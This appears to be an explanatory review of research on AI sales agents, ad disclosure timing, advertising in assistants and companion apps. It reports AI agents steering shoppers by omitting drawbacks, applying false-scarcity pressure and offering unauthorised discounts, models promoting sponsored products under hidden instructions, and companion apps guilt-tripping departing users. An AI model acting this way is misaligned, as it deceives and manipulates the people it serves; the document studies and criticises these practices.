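The differences in technique statistically account for more than half of the influence that the concealed chatbots lost. A pitch that treats the alternatives almost fairly is harder to notice, but it gives people less reason to choose the sponsored product.

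A shopper who checks a pitch for lies would miss most of this steering. The agent in the mattress conversation could truthfully mention that one rival mattress runs warm and another takes a while to get used to, but mention no similar drawbacks of the mattress that pays a commission. The user would have to know what the agent had left out to notice the steering.

Matching a product to a person's tastes also requires information about the person. The e-book readers revealed a little when they asked for a certain kind of novel. A person would reveal much more in six turns about sleep, work and back pain, so small talk might strengthen a pitch even if it didn't increase trust. Salvi and colleagues did not test this. They also picked the sponsored books at random from a relevant list, whereas a real advertiser could choose whom to target. But the books were cheap and fairly similar, and people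 may be much harder to steer when they have more to lose by choosing badly.

### Do chatbots increase sales?

Retailers also want to know whether an agent brings in purchases that would not otherwise have happened. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. One experiment, in September and October 2023, covered about 44,600 customers who asked a question before buying. Two-thirds got a generative AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying that customer service was unavailable.

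Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot. About 73 in every 1,000 customers with the chatbot bought something, compared with 60 in the other group, but buyers did not spend significantly more each. This comparison favors the chatbot, since customers whose questions go unanswered may well give up. In further experiments, the chatbot alone did about as well as human staff. When it could pass difficult questions to a human, customers spent 11.5% more than those who dealt only with humans, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

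Answering questions may explain the whole effect. Someone who asks whether a charger fits a Polish socket will buy it once they learn that it does, without being steered. The retailer did not share the transcripts, so Fang and colleagues could not separate the effects of information and persuasion. Their other results suggest that information matters a good deal. Better handling of search queries raised sales by 2.9% and fuller product descriptions by 2.1%, while AI-written advertising titles and promotional phone notifications had no significant effect.

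Return rates did not rise significantly, and ratings were slightly better if anything, which suggests that the chatbot was not talking people into things they did not want. This evidence is not conclusive, because many people will keep a disappointing $27 purchase if they would have to post it abroad. Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer during the project, and a third worked there.

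### Selling to simulated customers

Experiments like these need a cooperative retailer and thousands of shoppers, so developers often test sales agents on simulated customers instead, as Chang and Chen did with SalesAgent. The earlier *Salespeople vs SalesBot* (2023) compared human salespeople with conversational recommenders. SalesLLM, the benchmark in *Sell More, Play Less*, has 1,805 scenarios about consumer goods and financial products. Half the score comes from a language model that rates the selling, and half from a classifier that estimates whether the customer intends to buy.

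The scores agree closely with those of human raters who read the same conversations. The main weakness is the simulated customer. The researchers tested 15 models with two simulated customers, GPT-4o and CustomerLM, a model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The models ranked differently with each customer, as these results from the Chinese scenarios show.

| Sales model | Score with GPT-4o as customer | Rank | Score with CustomerLM as customer | Rank |
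|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.74 | Joint 1st | 7.03 | 2nd |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.52 | 3rd | 5.93 | Joint 6th |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.48 | 5th | 5.55 | 14th |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.01 | 8th | 7.14 | 1st |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English (1 would mean perfect agreement). A company that used one ranking to pick its sales agent could easily have picked a different agent using the other.

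CustomerLM is probably the more realistic of the two simulated customers. GPT-4o was easier to persuade, and in a separate test it took on the salesperson's role in about 17% of its turns, compared with 9% for CustomerLM. The benchmark's comparison with humans is weaker as a result, because the human salespeople sold only to the GPT-4o customer. Those salespeople, who had at least a year's experience, scored 6.33 in Chinese, below five of the models.

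A simulated customer that is too polite can hide the harm that sales pressure does. In one conversation, a customer played by CustomerLM asked for time to think. The agent, which ran on a model called Doubao, replied with a limited-time discount, said the product was popular and warned that it might run out. The customer then went from putting off the decision to refusing outright. GPT-4o, when it played the customer, tended to tolerate such pressure. Some agents also offered discounts that were not in their instructions. A real shop would have to honour or withdraw those offers, a problem that doesn't arise in a simulation because no purchase takes place.

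Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to make the customers more stubborn in *SmartSalesBench*, a benchmark built at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore. Agents try to sell Samsung phones to twelve invented buyers, including an Apple loyalist and a man worried about wasting money. They closed 16.1% of sales when they had up to five turns, 44.4% with up to ten, and 42.6% with up to twenty.

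A five-turn limit probably cut off the later stages of the agents' sales sequence, which ran from questions about the buyer's needs to the pitch, the buyer's objections and a final offer, so this is not evidence for chatting longer. The overall rate also depends on how Teja and colleagues wrote the buyers. Each one resists until the agent uses a particular argument, such as a monthly payment within budget for the man worried about money. With real customers, there may be no argument that would persuade them.

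### A vendor's trial of its own agent

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger test on real shoppers. Its results need more caution than those of Fang and colleagues because Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, the sales agent in the trial, and does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed.

Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to no agent, or to a GPT-5.2 agent with the same tools. Some sites also had a group that could chat with human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 15%. Visitors who chatted with Javo bought about as often as those who chatted with staff, and each conversation cost less than 2% as much.

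Javo also earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent. The two revenue figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned roughly 6% less than having no agent, though Tannenbaum does not report that comparison directly. If it is right, a shop can lose money by adding a capable general-purpose chatbot, which would be surprising after the retailer's experience in 2023. Alternatively, one of the two published figures may be wrong.

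Javo asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent. These questions were about the purchase, so they are not evidence for small talk. The trial did not test whether they caused the extra sales, and in a later paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), Tannenbaum accepts that it does not identify why Javo did better. That paper adds a small pilot with five invented shopping scenarios. A model told to sell proposed a next step in all five, compared with two for a model told to assist, but each clearly chose the right product in only three.

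Both of the trial's AI agents introduced themselves as AI shopping assistants in their greeting, and anyone who opens a chat window on a shop's website can guess that it is there to sell. Luo and colleagues had found in 2019 that telling customers early on that they were talking to a machine sharply reduced purchases, so Tannenbaum presents Javo's results as what remains after honest disclosure. But the trial did not test a version of Javo that omitted or delayed the greeting, so it cannot show whether disclosure reduced sales, or by how much.

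## What happens when disclosure comes early, late or never

Unlike Javo, an agent in a general chat app could hide that it is a machine, or that it is selling something, for several turns or permanently. Some experiments have varied when people learn that they are talking to a machine, and others when they learn that somebody is trying to sell them something. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine can lose a seller most of its sales or almost none, depending largely on what customers already believe. Disclosing the sales purpose often makes people more critical, but only if they notice the disclosure, understand it and still have time to use it.

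### From noticing a pitch to resisting it

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the persuasion knowledge model, which describes how people use the persuasion knowledge they have built up over the years. In the mattress conversation, the user would apply hers in three steps:

1. She notices a possible attempt to influence her, such as the remark that ten-year-old mattresses often sag.
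2. She infers a motive. Perhaps the app earns money if she buys.
3. She adjusts her response. She might discount the praise, look for flaws in it or end the conversation. She might also decide that the mattress suits her and buy it anyway.

Friestad and Wright pointed out that an action changes its meaning once somebody sees it as a tactic. If the user recognizes the small talk as a sales tactic, the agent's earlier question about her back may no longer seem like sympathy. Disclosing the sales purpose tells her the motive, so she doesn't have to work it out. Telling her only that the agent is a machine doesn't reveal the motive, since software can work for a shopper or a seller.

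Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) studied when people have enough attention for the second step. They compared people dealing with a salesperson, who had to manage their own side of the conversation, with people who only watched. When the sales motive came easily to mind, both groups thought the salesperson less sincere. When it did not, the customers tended to miss it and judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did.

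Engaging small talk could keep a customer busy in the same way. To answer a question about her sleep, she has to remember last night, decide how much to reveal and put it into words, which leaves her less attention for wondering why the agent asked. In *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising*, a review of 21 experiments on sponsored content, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) similarly report that television viewers who were absorbed in a programme were less likely to remember a notice about advertising in it. A typed conversation is less demanding in one respect, because the customer can reply at her own pace and scroll back.

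Small talk might also matter because it puts people in a good mood. In an experiment with online games that promoted a brand, a disclosure made players more critical only when they were in a good mood. Without a disclosure, the cheerful players were easily influenced, while those in a bad mood were suspicious anyway. If chat works like these games, the people who enjoy it most will most need a disclosure.

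### When the caller turns out to be a machine

The best-known experiment on timing concerns machine disclosure. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. The caller followed a fixed script and offered to renew the customer's loan. There were six groups:

- Inexperienced human workers made the call.
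- Proficient human workers made the call.
- The chatbot made the call and never disclosed that it was a machine.
- The chatbot disclosed this before the conversation.
- The chatbot disclosed this after the conversation.
- The chatbot disclosed this after the customer had decided whether to renew.

The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. This is a relative fall, so if 20 in 100 customers renewed with the undisclosed chatbot, about four would renew after the early disclosure.

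Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Luo and colleagues found that these customers bought less because they thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and empathetic, although customers who didn't know spoke to the same chatbot. The result held when the researchers accounted for people who hung up or did not answer. Customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly, which suggests the effect may have weakened as more people became used to chatbots.

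Later disclosure reduced sales less. In *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, a student's report on the experiment, Sisodiya (2025) reports that purchase rates were significantly higher when the disclosure came after the conversation or the decision than when it came first. This is hardly surprising for customers told after they had decided, because the disclosure could reduce sales only if they changed their minds.

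The group that learned after the conversation is more informative, because these customers heard the whole offer while possibly believing the caller was a person. They might have bought more than the early-disclosure group because they gave the offer a fair hearing, or because they formed a favourable impression of the caller that was hard to revise. Someone who thinks customers are prejudiced against machines will prefer the first explanation and see late disclosure as a way round the prejudice. But a customer may have good reasons to care whether the caller is a person, such as wanting someone to be answerable for what the caller promised about a loan.

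All six groups received an open offer to renew a loan, so customers knew why the company was calling. The 79.7% figure therefore measures the effect of disclosing that the caller was a machine, not how customers would react to learning that a friendly conversation had a sales purpose.

### When people already know it is a machine

None of the more recent experiments repeats the six-group design with a sales agent built on a current language model. The closest in form is a field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), in which a voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a machine made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The chatbot was offering work rather than asking for money, which may explain why the drop was so much smaller than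 in the loan calls. Giving the chatbot interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond, kept them on the line longer and increased their interest in accepting the job.

Telling people that a text chatbot is an AI may make no difference to how much it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 government policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, explaining that the chatbot was an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label.

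The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group correctly said that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The loan customers in 2019, by contrast, heard a voice on the telephone and had good reason to assume it was a person's.

This result does not show that disclosing that an agent is a machine no longer matters, though a company could easily read it that way. Disclosure probably matters little in a chat window on a shop's website, where Tannenbaum found that an openly artificial agent sold about as well as human staff, but it may still matter a great deal on the telephone, where synthetic speech has become much harder to recognise since 2019, or in a companion app that gives its agent a human name and a life story.

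The agent's manner can also change the effect of an early disclosure. *Feeling or thinking?* (He and Huang, 2026) compared two AI customer service agents for online courses, one that offered reassurance and encouragement and one that analysed the options. People disliked the reassuring agent more, partly because they thought it less intelligent. In a third experiment, with 120 participants, disclosing early that the agent was a machine reduced this disadvantage. A customer who knows from the start that the sympathy comes from software may judge it less harshly than one who finds out afterwards.

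This result suggests that a warm agent might sometimes gain from disclosing early, whereas the loan chatbot lost most of its sales by doing so. But He and Huang measured dislike of the agent, not purchases, and reassuring someone about choosing a course is not the same as small talk. They also cite research in which customers preferred disclosure before the conversation for services with a lot of personal contact, and after it for services with little. An agent that makes small talk for six turns seems closer to a service with a lot of personal contact.

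Never disclosing is also risky for the seller, because customers may find out for themselves. When Shi and colleagues left the label off their charity chatbot, the people who realised it was a bot were the least likely to donate.

### Sponsorship notices before, during and after

The best evidence on the effects of disclosing a sales purpose early or late comes from television. Companies pay to have their products appear in programmes, and broadcasters in many countries must tell viewers about it. In *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content*, Boerman and colleagues (2014) showed viewers a programme with a notice naming the advertiser, Alive Shoes. The notice appeared before the sponsored content, during it or at the end of the programme.

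When the notice came before or during the sponsored content, viewers were more likely to recognise the content as advertising. They then watched it more critically and formed a less favourable opinion of the brand. A notice at the end had none of these effects. By then, viewers had already watched the content as entertainment, and they apparently did not reconsider it.

Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013), as described in Boerman and van Reijmersdal's review, tested disclosure notices with a television programme and a sponsored blog. A notice shown afterwards lowered people's opinion of the brand, while one shown beforehand did not. They attributed this to people deliberately adjusting their opinion to compensate when they realise that something has influenced them.

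Boerman and van Reijmersdal think the wording of the notices may explain the contradiction. Campbell and colleagues' notices mentioned paid product placement or sponsored items but did not name the brand. Viewers who read such a notice at the beginning had to stay alert for an unknown advertiser, and many probably forgot to. Viewers who read it at the end could work out which brand it referred to.

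| Wording of the notice | Before the sponsored content | After the sponsored content |
|---|---|---|
| Names the brand (Boerman and colleagues) | Lower opinion of the brand | No effect |
| Does not name the brand (Campbell and colleagues) | No effect | Lower opinion of the brand |

This explanation is reasonable but untested, because no experiment varied both the wording and the timing. The two research teams also used different programmes and brands, and either difference could have produced the contradiction.

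If wording does matter this much, agents that chat first face a difficulty. The agent in the mattress conversation has not yet selected a product when it writes its first line, so it can name the mattress only at the pivot. At the start it can disclose that it earns commission on some products, but that kind of general notice had no effect when viewers saw it beforehand. For the user to understand its purpose, the agent would therefore need to disclose it twice, in general terms at the start and specifically when it begins to recommend something.

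### Notices that people miss or misunderstand

Timing makes no difference if people do not see the notice. In the television and film experiments that Boerman and van Reijmersdal review, the share of viewers who remembered seeing one ranged from 16% to 76%. In an eye-tracking experiment on three designs used in Europe, only 8% of viewers looked at a small "PP" logo (for "product placement"), while 88% looked at a sentence explaining that the programme contained product placement, and 94% looked when both appeared together. In another experiment, only about a fifth of participants knew what the logo meant.

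In a chat app, the equivalent of the logo is a small symbol or the word "partner" beside a purchase link. The equivalent of the sentence would be a plain statement in one of the agent's own messages, which the user is already reading. Viewers also remembered a notice better when it appeared in the middle or at the end of a programme than at the beginning. Even a notice that people remember is of limited use to them if it arrives after they have made up their minds, although a seller could cite this finding in favour of late disclosure.

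Even people who understand a notice may disregard it if they trust the person recommending the product. In one experiment, viewers watched Oprah Winfrey endorse a Samsung product on her programme. A notice warned some of them that Samsung was trying to influence them and that the programme gave a one-sided view. The notice made viewers doubt the product claims more only if they did not already find Winfrey very credible. Small talk made Rea seem more knowledgeable to its users. If it does the same for a sales agent, a later notice may have the least effect on the people most impressed by the small talk.

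Openness can also help the person who discloses. Readers of a blog found the blogger most credible when a notice plainly acknowledged payment for the review, and least credible when it mentioned only that sponsors might influence some posts. The vague wording may have made readers suspicious without telling them what to be suspicious of. The researchers measured trust in the blogger, not sales, but the result gives sellers a practical reason to be specific.

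### A warning before the conversation

Psychologists call a notice that comes before a persuasive message a forewarning. It lets people prepare counterarguments in advance and examine the message as they receive it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a strong forewarning in the same experiment as the AI label. A third group saw the label, and the card also explained that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The card named the policy, printed the chatbot's instructions and pointed out that they included hiding this aim. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the warning during the chat.

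In the group that saw the warning, support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. The chatbot was identical for all three, because its server received no information about which group a participant was in. People who saw the warning looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were hardly any angrier. They also stayed slightly longer than people who saw no warning, so leaving early does not explain the smaller effect.

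The warning also harmed the reputation of the campaign behind the chatbot. People who saw it thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect. This gives a campaign or a shop a motive to disclose that its chatbot is an AI but not what the chatbot is for, since it could then appear transparent while withholding the information that people would act on.

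Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested political persuasion, and their result may not apply to shopping. Salvi and colleagues' warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on which e-books people chose. The results may differ because people usually have some arguments of their own about a government policy, whereas the e-book readers, like a shopper who knows little about mattresses, had little with which to counter a chatbot's praise.

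The political warning was also much more detailed. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its aim might provoke more resistance than learning that it earns a commission, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the warning's parts. People also saw the warning only before the chat began. The experiment therefore shows that an early and very explicit disclosure of purpose can work, but not how much of the effect would remain if people saw the same warning after six turns.

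*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals without their knowledge until this was disclosed halfway through the session. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved showed no matching change. This could mean that people resent a late disclosure without becoming any harder to influence. The evidence is weak because everyone received the disclosure at the same point, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the ratings. The disclosure also concerned hidden sensing rather than a sale.

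### When the AI's profit motive is explicit

Many shoppers buy from human salespeople they know want to make money, but they may be less tolerant of software with the same motive. In *Artificial persuasion* (2026), Matthew Farmer and Dustin Harding studied AI sales agents with an explicit profit motive. According to Tannenbaum's summary, they found that signals of this motive can reduce what people are willing to pay for a product recommended by an AI, relative to one recommended by a human.

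An earlier paper by Yang, Gu and Chen (2023) suggests a reason. They found that an automated seller loses business when customers think it pursues only profit. A customer can believe that a human on commission also takes some pride in giving good advice, or would feel bad about selling someone the wrong mattress. That is harder to believe of a program set up to maximise sales.

If that is right, the two disclosures together could reduce sales by more than their separate effects would suggest. A customer who learns only that the agent is software might assume it is neutral, and a customer who learns only about the commission might imagine a decent salesperson. Someone who learns both has neither reassurance. Sellers would therefore have an incentive to make the two disclosures at different times, but Farmer and Harding's result concerns the difference between AI and human sellers and does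 not show whether this would work.

Admitting a product's flaw might also help a friendly agent sell it. In *Can Chatbots Be Persuasive?*, Schwede, Meyer and colleagues ran a vignette study in which 288 people read a conversation with a chatbot that recommended headphones. In some versions, the chatbot volunteered a minor drawback of the product. This made people more interested in buying, but only when the chatbot's manner was warm or competent rather than neutral.

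Participants considered the drawback less important than the product's good points, which is the kind of drawback a seller would choose to mention. An agent could likewise mention its commission as if sharing a small confidence with a friend, and gain trust by doing so. Schwede and colleagues did not test this, but because it could happen, the wording of a disclosure needs as much scrutiny as its timing, especially if the same model writes both the pitch and the disclosure.

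### A late notice after small talk

None of these experiments varies both small talk and when the agent's sales purpose is disclosed. He and Huang came closest, by varying both an agent's manner and when people were told it was a machine. The effect of a late notice after a friendly chat can therefore only be inferred, and the existing results point in two directions. Small talk might weaken the notice by making the agent more credible and taking up the user's attention. It might also make people react more strongly to the notice, because someone who has confided in the agent has more reason to feel used.

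A late notice will probably fail even when the user reads it. If the agent in the mattress conversation mentions its commission beside the purchase link, the user has already decided that the agent is considerate and the mattress suitable. To correct for the commission, she would have to recall the earlier messages and work out which parts it had influenced. Campbell and colleagues' participants did correct their opinion of a brand afterwards, but lowering one's opinion of a brand slightly is easier than reconstructing a conversation. She also can't tell whether an honest adviser would have recommended the same mattress.

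She may also have already decided to buy, and she may stick with that decision, as most of the e-book readers did when they learned late about the steering. Changing her mind would take effort, and the notice gives her no other mattress to consider.

The information she has given is even harder to recover. By the time she reads the notice, the agent has already used some of her answers to shape its pitch. A notice given when the agent turns from small talk to selling would also come too late for her to withhold those answers.

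The experiments on timing have mostly left this loss out. The loan chatbot followed a fixed script that did not depend on customers confiding in it, and television viewers reveal nothing to the programme they are watching. Both kinds of experiment measured what people bought or what they thought of a brand. A late disclosure could look harmless by those measures even if people had told the agent far more than they would have told a seller.

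## Selling inside assistants and companion apps

Most of the experiments on disclosure covered a single conversation, but people use general assistants and companion apps for months, and a company can start selling long after they have come to rely on the software. The operator in the mattress conversation earned a commission from the start, whereas people who began using ChatGPT in 2023 saw no ads. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026.

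If OpenAI had no plan to sell advertising in 2023, it hid nothing from its users then. Those users still ended up in much the same position as someone who hears about a commission late, because they had formed habits and confided in the assistant before it carried ads. The company could not have warned them at the start, so it could only tell them when the ads arrived and let them decide what would happen to their older conversations. TechRadar compared the change to a group chat in which one member suddenly publishes a sponsored post.

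It is unclear whether months of use make people easier to sell to, since Ischen's participants trusted a chatbot no more after three weeks than at the start. The information people disclose over that time may be more useful to a seller than any added trust. Someone who has mentioned poor sleep, a sore back and a house move over several months has already answered most of the mattress agent's questions, even though nobody planned those chats to collect the answers.

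A company can make money from such conversations in three ways. It can show a labelled mattress ad below the assistant's answer, use what the person said to choose the ads she sees in another app, or have the assistant recommend a sponsored mattress in its reply. She can see that someone paid for the ad below the answer. The ad in the other app may also be labelled, but she cannot tell from the label that a conversation led to it. The recommendation in the reply may look like ordinary advice.

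### Labelled ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has the most fully documented advertising of the large assistants. By October 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users and carried ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

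ChatGPT shows ads below replies on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, with a label and some visual separation from the answer. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company is also testing ads with several images, which appear while ChatGPT generates a picture and disappear when it is finished. The more expensive plans have no ads, and neither do accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. Free users can also remove ads by accepting fewer messages and tools.

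The help page sets no minimum number of turns before an ad. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns, so an early remark can affect a later ad. If personalisation is on, older chats and saved memories can also affect it. Users can switch personalisation off, but the ads will still depend on the current conversation.

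Advertisers can describe in plain language what they offer, who might want it and when it would be useful. OpenAI calls these descriptions context hints. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked how to build muscle and saw an ad for high-protein meal kits. The user hadn't asked about meals, but ChatGPT's answer had discussed protein. The paper also tests a kind of hint aimed partly at people who have recognised a problem but are not yet looking for a product, much like the customers in SalesBot whose wishes the software had to infer.

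When several ads are eligible, OpenAI runs a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a common version of this auction, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its ad's relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a mattress maker bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a furniture chain bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5. The mattress maker wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays $1.50 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.67 a click. An advertiser can therefore pay less by matching its ad more closely to what the user has been talking about.

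In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which mostly used lists of about ten ads, context hints moved an ad up by between roughly half a place and just over one place. They ran these tests on ranking systems they had built themselves, so the gain in ChatGPT could be different.

How often people see ads depends heavily on what they discuss. Lurie and colleagues recorded 3,602 ads in an audit of 127,801 US conversations, or about three for every hundred. When SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing tools, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial questions, ads appeared on about 26% of them. Search Engine Land reported that about one in seven of those ads was effectively unrelated to the question. Unrelated ads made up 2.6% of those shown for questions about pets, but more than half of those for questions about relationships. One question about dating apps produced an ad for a clothing retailer.

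### What OpenAI promises about the answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot shape or rank them. The ads run on separate systems, and by default ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its reply. A user who wants to discuss an ad with ChatGPT has to share it first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) also gives an engineering reason for the separation: a fault in the advertising service does not delay the reply.

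This arrangement makes it hard for one advertiser to change one answer. It would not by itself prevent a slower influence, such as OpenAI training later models to bring up subjects that attract advertisers. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for time spent. But the company now has a financial reason to care which subjects come up. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* also doubts that a grey background and the word "Sponsored" separate an ad from an answer very well, and notes that Google's ad labels became less conspicuous over the years.

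OpenAI also keeps ads away from personal health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations more generally. The mattress conversation would be a hard case, because "I've been sleeping badly" could be a health complaint, a sign of distress or the start of a shopping trip. If the system classified it as shopping, it could show an ad to a user who was mostly looking for sympathy.

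### Google and Amazon

Google's ads can appear above or below the AI Overviews in its search results and, in some countries, inside them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google chooses these ads through its existing search auction, so they can appear with the first answer, without any earlier conversation. The paper quotes OpenAI's promise about the independence of its answers, but for Google it describes only where the ads appear and how they are ranked. An ad inside an overview is also closer to the advice than one below a ChatGPT reply.

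Google extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Its separate Gemini app still had no ads in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) wrote that Google had "so far held back". Google was therefore showing ads in the product people use for quick searches, but not in the one where they are more likely to have long conversations.

Amazon's assistant, Rufus, belonged to a shop, so its sales purpose was much easier to guess. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (January 2026) reported that Rufus increasingly featured ads. But a customer can't tell from the setting alone whether a supplier paid for a particular suggestion. Rufus's successor, Alexa for Shopping, also connects to conversations at home, which may not look like shopping.

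### Conversations that choose ads elsewhere

Meta, which already sells ads on Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see in its apps. In its example, a chat about hiking could lead to ads for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics for this purpose. The promise does not settle whether advertisers could ever influence Meta AI's replies.

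With this channel, the chat and the pitch happen in different apps and perhaps on different days. Meta AI can answer the question about hiking well without recommending anything, so someone judging only the conversation would find nothing wrong with it. The user later sees boots in a feed where ads are normal, and can tell from the label that the boots are an ad, but not that the earlier chat was part of the selling.

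Conversation data can also leave a chatbot through tracking software. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) entered a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the data each one sent out. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay visitors' sessions. These recordings show where the data went, but not whether anyone used it to choose an ad.

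OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. But advertisers can send OpenAI records of who went on to buy.

### Promotion inside the reply

OpenAI has promised to keep paid promotion out of ChatGPT's replies, and Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of both ads and unrequested product placements. These promises don't limit what the companies' models can do, and a business that builds its own chatbot on one of these models writes its own instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* showed that leading models will promote sponsored books when a hidden instruction tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged towards a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice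 as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table countered sponsored recommendations in twelve models, so users may have a simple defence. A table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side, which makes the difference harder to obscure with flattering prose. It would help less if the model chose which products to include, and users have to suspect the recommendation before they think of asking for a table.

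A chatbot can promote products even when the user hasn't asked about shopping. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot built to work ads into its answers. Given 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, it mentioned the promoted product in 433 replies. A small "Sponsored" link in the corner opened an explanation, but the ad was part of the answer, so a reader would have to work out which sentences were advertising.

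*LLMAdBench* (2026) contains 258 conversations for studying where such ads are placed. Each conversation has versions with the ad in four different places, with and without a label. Human raters compare the versions and judge separately which flows better and which makes the ad easier to notice. GPT-4's smoothness rating for SalesAgent did not separate these qualities. With separate judgments, researchers can check whether people tend to miss the ad in the placement they find smoothest.

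### When the relationship is the product

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character. A shop's chatbot uses rapport to sell something else, but users of companion apps pay for the rapport itself, usually by buying a subscription or extra features. Some apps also show ads. Users know that they are dealing with software run by a company, but they may not know why the character says a particular thing at a particular moment.

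De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. A farewell clearly signals to the software that the user is about to leave, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye. The researchers tested six apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

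| App | Emotionally manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time. Including it would lower the average to about 31%. Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to respond this way. But one app can't prove that its business model explains the difference, and the researchers did not see the instructions or training behind any of the replies.

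They then tested whether such replies keep people talking. Each of 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. The companion answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate vignette study, 1,137 people read one of the same five replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

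| The companion's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
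| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

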